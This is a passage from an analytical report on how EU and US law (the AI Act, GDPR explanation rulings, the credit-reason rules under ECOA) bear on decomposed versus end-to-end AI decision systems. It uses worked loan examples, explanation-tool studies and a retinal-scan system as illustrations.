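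A pipeline should need less retesting than an end-to-end model after a modification. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A vendor that replaced the file converter could retest the conversion and check the effect on the extracted skills and the ranking, without retesting the scheduling software. Retraining an end-to-end model can change almost any part of its behaviour, so its vendor would find it harder to justify skipping tests.

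The advantage is smaller when components depend closely on one another. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. By itself, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarms were validated on the old estimates and may now work less well. The risks of the whole system can therefore change without a substantial modification to any part, and Schnurr asks for guidance on such cases.

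Schnurr also considers several smaller changes to a hiring tool that ranks candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer might use it for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Any of these changes could alter the risks, and how the Act treats them often depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Replacing the model matters most for pipelines built on a single language model, because it alters every stage that calls that model. Separate stages then save little retesting.

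Providers can reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance. In its first assessment, the CV vendor could state that it will occasionally replace the converter, and that any new one must misread fewer than one word in 200 (an invented figure) and keep the ranking's error rates within set limits. A vendor of an end-to-end model can also set limits on the final ranking, but it has no separate conversion step to confine changes to. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial-modification rules, perhaps with a periodic check for small changes that add up to a large one. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies that often update their software would welcome that approach.

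### Which incentives to decompose survive

If the final guidelines keep paragraph 75, a company gains nothing under the filter by splitting up the part of a system that leads to a decision. It can still gain by keeping other functions separate from that part. For example, an interview scheduler that is genuinely separate needs no high-risk technical file, and its maker can update it without reassessing the ranking tool.

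The 2026 amendments, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, apply a similar rule to regulated products. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A machine builder therefore has a reason to keep such functions separate from those that protect people.

Planned replacement of components is probably the most useful remaining incentive to split the decision-making part itself. It favours components with stable, testable outputs, but companies have to weigh it against the extra supplier agreements.

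These incentives depend on what a component does and where its output goes, and hardly at all on whether people can read it. A ranking stage can't qualify for the filter even if it has a complete, readable trace, but an opaque scheduler can. Article 6(3) therefore gives the software company no reason to show the loan officer an intermediate income figure drawn from the payslips and used for the score.

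## The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The refused applicant may have a better claim to that income figure under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan example, that is normally the bank, even if another company built the system. The AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet reached a court, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has already ruled on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain.

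### What the articles require

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

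Three other articles require a company to tell people how it uses their data: Article 13 when it collects the data from them, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when they ask. If the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three also require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person.

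None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation, but Recital 71 includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in its list of safeguards. Scholars were soon arguing about whether this mention made any difference.

### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR requires companies to explain how their systems work in general, but not how they reached a particular decision. A company has to give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 before it decides anything, so these can only describe the system in general. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences. Recital 71 does mention an explanation of a particular decision, but it isn't binding, and lawmakers left the explanation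 out of the safeguards in Article 22 itself. On this view, the bank would have to tell applicants that it scores them on income and debts, but not why one of them got 7.8 per cent.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least help that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining its decisions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, someone who really understands the model and knows the input can work out the answer.

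In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether the right would help people. They doubted that machine-learning models could be explained in ways that ordinary people would find useful, or that most people had the time and expertise to act on the explanations. They had more hope for measures that don't depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification. But they saw some promise in explanations focused on one person's case, and in methods that study a model from outside by querying it, which a developer could use without revealing trade secrets.

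### When a score is already a decision

The first of the two rulings that changed the debate arose from a case in Germany. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

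The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it grants or refuses a contract. SCHUFA's position was that it had made no decision. That would have left nobody who owed OQ an explanation, since a lender generally doesn't know how an agency arrives at a score. The CJEU said that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

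A firm therefore can't escape the GDPR by selling the risk score as a service and leaving the lending rule to the bank. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act treat split systems similarly. It is less clear what would happen if a separate firm ran only the document extraction. A table of pay figures doesn't evaluate the applicant, but one wrong entry can decide the result.

A lot depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. An analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* calls that premise questionable, because agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. But lenders' refusal records would be better evidence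 of what they do than their contractual promises. The objection is stronger for a lender whose staff approve, say, a third of low-scoring applicants, because the score is then one factor among several.

According to the same article, Hamburg's data protection authority thinks the ruling applies to AI-based decision systems more generally. If courts agree, the bank could not avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign off on refusals that almost always follow the system's recommendation. This would be true of both the pipeline and the end-to-end model.

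### The ten-euro phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to do so, or at least by failing to justify withholding the explanation. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, the opposite of what the operator had apparently received.

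When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert said it should disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

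The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. Before the judgment, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) gave an advisory opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, citing all three 2017 papers. He thought the agency should describe its method, its criteria and their weighting, but need not disclose an algorithm that a layperson couldn't understand. In his view, the information also had to be complete enough for CK to verify that the method and criteria had led to the result.

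The CJEU settled the main point of the 2017 dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and its result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people can't contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

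Several details of the judgment matter for system design:

- A complex formula isn't an explanation, and neither is "the detailed description of all the steps". Neither is concise or intelligible enough.
- The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.
- For profiling like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result.

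For a fully automated loan refusal, this right may leave little for Article 86 of the AI Act to add.

### A trace is too much, and a query may be enough

Under this ruling, the bank in the loan example can't simply send the applicant the pipeline's trace, which had looked like the pipeline's big advantage. Someone has to turn the trace into a short account. The statement about how different data would have changed the decision is a counterfactual explanation, which the bank can produce for almost any model it can run.

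Wachter and Mittelstadt, this time with Chris Russell, had proposed counterfactuals for this purpose later in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The basic idea fits in one line. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f*(*x*) the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and *t* the threshold for approval. The bank looks for the altered data *x′* that

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*,

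where *d* measures the size of the change. A simple choice for *d* is to divide the change in each entry by how much that entry typically varies between applicants, then add up the results. Without this step, a change of 100 euros in the loan amount would count as much as a change of 100 euros in monthly income.

In the loan example, the default risk was 7.8 per cent and the limit was 6. In terms of repayment, *f*(*x*) is 92.2 per cent and *t* is 94. The earlier correction of income from 2,293 to 2,460 euros reduced the default risk to 5.6 per cent. If the risk falls steadily between those two incomes, it reaches 6 per cent at about 2,430 euros. Suppose the bank also finds two other changes that would be just enough (these figures and the typical variations are invented):

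| Change that leads to approval | Size of change | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income from 2,293 to 2,430 euros | 137 | 800 | 0.17 |
| Monthly debt payments from 310 to 220 euros | 90 | 250 | 0.36 |
| Loan from 12,000 to 9,000 euros | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |

The formula selects the change in income. The bank could find this change by trial and error. If it started with a range of 1,000 euros and halved the range ten times, it would get the answer to about the nearest euro. It wouldn't need to look at the network's weights or any intermediate output. With the end-to-end model, staff would have to alter the figures on copies of the payslips and resubmit the file, which is clumsier but possible.

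The smallest change isn't always the most useful to know about. This applicant can't easily earn another 137 euros a month, but could ask for a smaller loan immediately. All three statements are true, so the choice of *d* gives the bank some freedom over what to tell people.

If courts generally accept counterfactuals, the GDPR gives the bank little reason to prefer a pipeline, because the bank can buy or build a query tool for its end-to-end model. But the CJEU said only that the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, not that every court must or that a counterfactual would always be enough by itself.

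### What a counterfactual leaves out

The words "actually applied" give a defender of pipelines a good reply. An explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what really produced the result, and Dun & Bradstreet's story about equal weighting apparently did not. A counterfactual passes this test in a narrow sense if the bank finds it by querying the real model, since that model really would have given the other answer. (Other explanation methods, especially those that query a simpler imitation of the model, raise problems of reliability that a later section covers.)

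But a true counterfactual can leave out a lot. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. "We would have accepted you with 137 euros more income" could be true of a model that also gives women worse scores. Since people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, a bank that sends only a counterfactual probably hasn't explained enough.

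The pipeline has an advantage here because the bank can list everything its risk network receives, which is only the entries in the extracted table and the income estimate. If sex and address aren't among them, the bank can say so, though it should still check whether other entries are proxies for them. The end-to-end model receives the whole file, including the applicant's name and address and every purchase on the bank statements. The bank can say that the model had access to all of this, but it would need tests to find out how the model used it.

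The bank could also base a short letter on the pipeline's stages:

> We read your average net pay from your payslips as 2,293 euros a month. Our scoring model used this figure, your existing debts and the loan you asked for to estimate a 7.8 per cent risk of default. We refuse applications above 6 per cent. We would have approved yours if your income had been about 2,430 euros a month.

Four sentences cover the procedure, the main data and a counterfactual. The applicant, who earns 2,460 euros, will notice the mistake in the first sentence. If the bank used the end-to-end model, it could write some form of the last sentence and perhaps add a general description of the model, but it couldn't write the first sentence.

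The letter is short partly because the pipeline has only four stages. With twenty, the bank would have to choose which to mention, and a poor choice could mislead the applicant. The letter would also be false if the engineers had trained the components jointly and the "income estimate" no longer matched income. Nor does the letter explain how the network arrived at 7.8 per cent. If a national court followed Richard de la Tour and asked for the weight of each factor, the bank would have to estimate the weights with a post-hoc method for either design.

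### The applicant's right to the data

Article 15 also gives people a right to access their personal data. The CJEU treated this right, which people use to check whether the data are correct, as separate from the explanation. The right covers data a company has generated as well as data it has collected, and the court said CK could use it to obtain the credit profile that the agency had sent to the operator.

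By the same reasoning, an income estimate of 2,293 euros is personal data too, so if the bank stores it, the GDPR probably entitles the applicant to see it. The AI Act doesn't clearly require the bank to keep this figure. The end-to-end model's internal numbers might also count as personal data, but nobody could use them to spot a misread payslip.

Under this right, a bank that stores every intermediate output has more to disclose, and more errors for applicants to find, than a bank that deletes them after making the decision. The GDPR also forbids companies to keep identifiable data for longer than they need. A cautious bank might therefore build a pipeline but delete much of this intermediate output, though it would then find its letters to applicants harder to defend.

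### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this position because it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

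Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts, because companies don't have to disclose the algorithm. A counterfactual reveals especially little about the model. The bank can tell an applicant that 2,430 euros would have been enough without disclosing anything about how the model treats other people, although someone who collected many such letters could start to reconstruct the model.

The pipeline's trace becomes more valuable when a dispute reaches an authority or a court. It is too long to serve as an explanation for the applicant, but a court-appointed expert could use it to check that the bank's four-sentence letter is true. To check a letter about the end-to-end model, the expert would have to run the model, preferably the version the bank used at the time, which is feasible if the bank has kept that version and the file. However, a pipeline's owner might face more secrecy claims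 if it bought the components from several suppliers.

### Enforcement and the proposed changes to Article 22

Both rulings left the final decisions to national courts. The Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid legal basis for its automated scores, which the court seriously doubted. The Vienna court had to decide exactly what CK should receive. Fines can also be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Rijo emphasises the absence of a human decision-maker, which a company can't remedy by choosing between a decomposed pipeline and an end-to-end model.

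Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. This proposal is separate from the package's changes to the AI Act, which have since become law. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

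The member states seem to have had doubts as well. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated in a recital that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is due to agree its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and only then can the two sides negotiate. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

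The Commission's proposed change to the contract exception would affect when a company may automate a decision, but not what it has to explain afterwards. If the change became law and the duty to explain stayed as it is, more banks could refuse loans without a loan officer, and more applicants would be entitled to an explanation.

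## Credit decisions: stated reasons and model validation

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The systems lenders have built under this requirement are some of the best evidence on whether a duty to explain favours pipelines.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

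Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just report that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The explanation "Your default risk was 7.8 per cent and our limit is 6" would therefore not meet the US requirement, although it accurately describes the last two stages of the loan pipeline.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out any principal factor. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

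This is much less than the bank's four-sentence letter under the GDPR. The applicant whose payslip the system misread might receive only the word "income", without the figure that would reveal the mistake.

One comment covers systems with several parts. If a lender combines a credit score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses them, the lender must give reasons based on what the underwriter considered, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the underwriter then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both components. A lender that automatically refuses bankrupt applicants must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

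The loan pipeline suits this rule well because the trace shows which stage produced the refusal. But the rule doesn't require a lender to use a staged pipeline, and a lender with an end-to-end model has only one component to explain.

### How lenders compute the reasons

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can pick reasons from a scorecard by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

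Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 45 | 60 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 48 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 55 | 35 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 185 | 203 | 245 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses the most points on credit history (18), then debts (10) and income (7). Compared with everyone, the applicant loses the most on income (22), then credit history (20) and debts (15). Both lists are lawful, so even a fully readable model doesn't have a single correct list of reasons.

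A neural network has no points to compare. Many lenders and their suppliers use SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model uses only income and debts. It predicts a 4 per cent risk of default for an average applicant, 5.5 per cent if it knows only this applicant's income, 4.5 per cent if it knows only their debts, and 7.8 per cent if it knows both. SHAP averages the effect of adding income first and adding it second:

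income = ½ × (5.5 − 4.0) + ½ × (7.8 − 4.5) = 2.4 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 1.4 points for debts. The two add up to 3.8, the whole difference between this applicant and the average, and income is listed as the first reason because it contributes more. With hundreds of inputs there are too many combinations to try, so the software approximates. LIME, a rival method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the applicant's data and takes the reasons from the linear model.

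The lender then has to translate the inputs into "reason codes", the short phrases that appear in the letter. A model might use separate counts of mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and the lender could translate all three as "mortgage delinquency".

### The two circulars

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that lenders must give reasons for adverse credit decisions whatever technology they use. It adds that lenders whose models are too opaque for them to identify those reasons cannot use their lack of understanding as a defence. According to an endnote, post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

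The CFPB released its second circular in September 2023 and later published it in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024). It concerns the checklist of common reasons on the official sample forms. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an adequate reason. "Purchasing history" probably isn't adequate either if the lender cut a customer's credit because of the kinds of shop they used. This rules out some of the vaguer reason codes and makes the translation step harder for a model with many unusual inputs.

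The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. However, they were only statements of policy, and the text they relied on remains in the statute, the regulation and the commentary. The agency also amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, describes three changes, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. The best known removes liability under ECOA for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent.

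A lender therefore still can't use its model's complexity as a defence. The agency has withdrawn its explicit warning about post-hoc approximations, but a reason from a bad approximation would still fail to "accurately describe" what the model scored. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

### What bank validators ask

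Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that their models work. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation: assessing whether the design is sound, comparing predictions with what happened, and monitoring the model in use. Assessing the design means examining the main modelling choices, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests. For the loan pipeline, a validator might ask why the bank averages three months of pay and whether that suits seasonal workers.

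According to the guidance, some models may be more practical to validate with interpretability measures or comparisons with other models than by assessing the theory behind them. The guidance thus explicitly accepts substitutes for readable structure, and a bank can validate an opaque risk network with SHAP and a benchmark model.

The guidance clearly covers only one part of the loan pipeline, the risk network. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as the income average, and fixed rules, such as the lending rule. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the document extraction if a generative language model does it. Banks should still control the excluded tools in other ways. A validator could still ask about misread payslips, because testing the network includes checking the quality of its inputs. The validator would also consider how the bank's models depend on one another,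 which could mean extra work for a pipeline with several models.

The guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

With the replacement, the agencies also rescinded an older document that may have mattered more for model structure, the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) cites that document in explaining that developers in practice have to show an intuitive, defensible link between each relationship in a model and the risk of default. This requirement concerns a model's inner workings, and a lender could meet it much more easily with a short scorecard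 than with a large network.

Supervisors are writing new material on AI. KPMG reports that the agencies expected to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The OCC (2026) has given examiners a framework that covers AI in credit decisions and includes testing, documentation and auditability. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received suggested questions and risk tiers in September. These efforts could restore some of the pressure on opaque models, depending on how examiners use the new material.

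### The European rules for credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, with its logic and risks, and a review of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions, this right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision.

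The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and to verify that information where appropriate. This requirement is probably a better argument for readable stages than the right to an explanation is. With the loan pipeline, a bank can show which income figure it used and which payslips the figure came from. If a single model reads the whole file and returns only a decision, the bank would have to verify income separately, and even then it couldn't easily show that the model used the verified figure.

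The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring leaves out fraud detection and lending to companies. According to the Act's preamble, the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need should not count as high-risk either. But EU banking law requires banks that use internal ratings for capital to rely on those ratings when approving credit. The same risk network may therefore be outside the high-risk category when it calculates capital and inside it when it helps to refuse an individual credit. Separating the two uses in software wouldn't remove the high-risk duties that apply to credit decisions about individuals.

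### A credit model made of readable groups

Some researchers have tried to make the score itself readable. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents what it calls a two-layer additive risk model, built in response to a public challenge from FICO, a large US credit-scoring company. The team, which includes the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describes the model more fully in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

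FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for credit secured on homes, with 23 inputs each. The model works in three steps.

1. It cuts each input into ranges and gives points for each range. One input is an outside risk estimate, where higher is better. An applicant with 33 gets 1.799 points of risk, and one with 78 gets −0.326. The training forbids negative points where a worse value should add risk, so a worse risk estimate can never improve the result.
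2. It sorts the inputs into ten groups, or subscales, such as missed payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Each subscale adds up its own points and turns the total into a probability of default.
3. It multiplies the ten probabilities by weights, adds them up and turns the sum into the final probability.

In symbols, with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), the calculation is

*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + points in group *k*), and then *r* = σ(*b* + α₁*r*₁ + … + α₁₀*r*₁₀).

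Here *r*ₖ is the estimate from one subscale, *r* is the final estimate, and *b*ₖ and *b* are constants. None of the weights α can be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale can't lower the final risk.

This is a small decomposed pipeline, and all its calculations can be inspected, unlike those of the risk network in the loan example. The team first trains each subscale separately to predict default, so its output clearly represents the risk suggested by that group alone. They can then adjust all the parts together in very small steps. Larger steps could make it unclear what each subscale represents, as joint training would for the loan pipeline's income estimate.

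The reasons come directly from the model's calculation. For one demonstration applicant with a 95.2 per cent predicted risk, the two largest contributions came from missed payments (1.973) and the age of accounts (1.947). The model also lists the two largest factors within each. For account age, both factors are thresholds on the same input, an average of 48 months or less and an average of 69 months or less. A lender would have to merge these into one reason.

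The usual measure of accuracy here is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Chen and colleagues found:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 0.806 |
| Same points system without groups | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression on the ranges | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) on the ranges | 0.800 |
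| Best neural network on the ranges | 0.800 |
| XGBoost on the original inputs | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression on the original inputs | 0.771 |

The readable model did at least as well as the opaque ones, so on these data a lender would lose no accuracy by using it. But the gain in accuracy came from cutting the inputs into ranges, and grouping the inputs added almost nothing. A lender that wanted only accuracy and a lawful list of reasons could therefore use the ungrouped version.

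It is also a fairly easy case for a readable model, because it has only 23 inputs, all named, and one of them, the outside risk estimate, already combines many other facts. That estimate forms a subscale by itself. The model shows exactly how much the estimate contributed, but not how the outside supplier produced it.

### Testing the explanation software

In a Stanford study for FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools on a much larger dataset. They used credit records for more than 600,000 people to predict serious default within two years of opening a credit card. A logistic regression with 44 inputs had an AUC of 0.820, while XGBoost and a neural network, each with all 652 inputs, reached 0.871 and 0.860.

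Complexity did help here, but the simple model also had far fewer inputs, and nobody built a two-layer model on these data. Technology companies contributed six more models, including a 20-input model designed to be interpretable and a version of XGBoost with constraints like those in Rudin's model. The study doesn't report which score belongs to which model, but the lowest of the six was 0.844. The constrained models therefore closed nearly half or more of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost.

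To test the stated reasons, the researchers selected 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a default risk above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five companies named the four main drivers for each applicant, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named drivers. If those drivers explain the refusal, the model should refuse those applicants too. In the second, they improved the four drivers and measured how much the predicted risk fell.

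| Tool, on the complex models | Lookalikes accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refusals turned into approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, harmful inputs only | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The figures are averages, and lower is better in the first two columns. The best tools found inputs closely related to the refusal. LIME's reasons were barely better than random ones on the first test, and "improving" them raised the predicted risk slightly. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the second test.

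Small differences between versions of SHAP also mattered. Some versions ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant, and these versions did worse on the complex models. A lender that buys explanation software without testing it could easily send people the wrong reasons.

Even good tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools had an average of 1.8 of their four drivers in common for the same applicant, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, the average for the complex models rose to about 2.3. Lenders group inputs similarly when they turn them into reason codes. The two-layer model groups inputs as part of its calculation, while these tools group the explanations afterwards without changing the model.

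The tools were less useful for advising applicants. Companies also had to find realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the complex models, a few changes were often not enough, since each input had only a small effect.

The study couldn't test the final translation into reason codes because the data provider had hidden some input names. It is therefore evidence that software can find relevant inputs in an opaque model, but not that the letters applicants receive are accurate.

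### Which way the duty pushed lenders

The duty to give reasons seems to have favoured simpler models first and explanation software later. Blattner and Spiess report that many lenders held back from machine learning, or used it in forms that limited its value, because they were unsure whether they could comply with the rules. Others added constraints to complex models or bought tools to explain them. But the duty does not fully explain the use of scorecards, which lenders were already using before 1976. Even without the duty, a bank may want constraints because it distrusts a model that raises an applicant's score for missed payments.

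In credit decisions, there is less sign of a push towards decomposed pipelines. Regulation B requires lenders to state which factors counted, and they can identify these from a scorecard or with SHAP. It doesn't require intermediate outputs. Some credit scores have subscales, and FICO groups the data in its score into five categories, but a lender can comply without either.

The duty does favour one division, between reading the documents and scoring the applicant. All the tools in the FinRegLab study worked on tables whose columns stood for definite facts about a person. If a model takes in photographs of payslips, SHAP can point to a patch of pixels, but a lender can't give that as a reason in a letter. The lender could look for counterfactuals instead, but it would have to guess in advance which facts to test and might miss the principal reason. Extracting a table first is much easier.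 Once the lender has that table, it has little reason under Regulation B to divide the scoring further.

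## Medical imaging and automated driving: what regulators have accepted

Regulators of medical imaging and automated driving can judge a system by how often it fails, as well as by an explanation of how it works. The makers of a medical test can run it on several hundred patients, ask specialists to examine the same patients, and count the mistakes. Developers of automated cars can count crashes. A lender, by contrast, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Companies in both imaging and driving have divided the same job in different ways. Screening for diabetic eye disease gives the cleaner comparison, because one US agency has authorised several rival products under the same regulation.

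### A diagnosis in two steps

The clearest decomposed design in this field is a research system that reads OCT scans. OCT works rather like ultrasound, but with near-infrared light, and gives a three-dimensional picture of the retina. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe the system, which the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It has two stages:

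1. *Tissue map.* One network labels each point of the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. It learned from 877 scans on which people had marked the tissues by hand, usually on about three of the 128 slices.
2. *Diagnosis.* A second network takes the map and estimates the probability of each diagnosis. It also recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans and the decisions that turned out to be right for those patients.

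A clinician who sees "urgent" on the screen can open the map and check, slice by slice, whether the diseased tissue that the first network marked is there. The viewer also shows the thickness and volume of each tissue. The team trained five copies of the first network, so where a scan is blurred, the clinician can see how the five maps differ. The second network is as opaque as the risk network in the loan example.

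The team tested the system on 997 patients whose later medical records showed the correct referral. It got 55 wrong, an error rate of 5.5 per cent. Eight clinicians judged the same scans, and the best two had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 per cent. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral. When the clinicians also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance.

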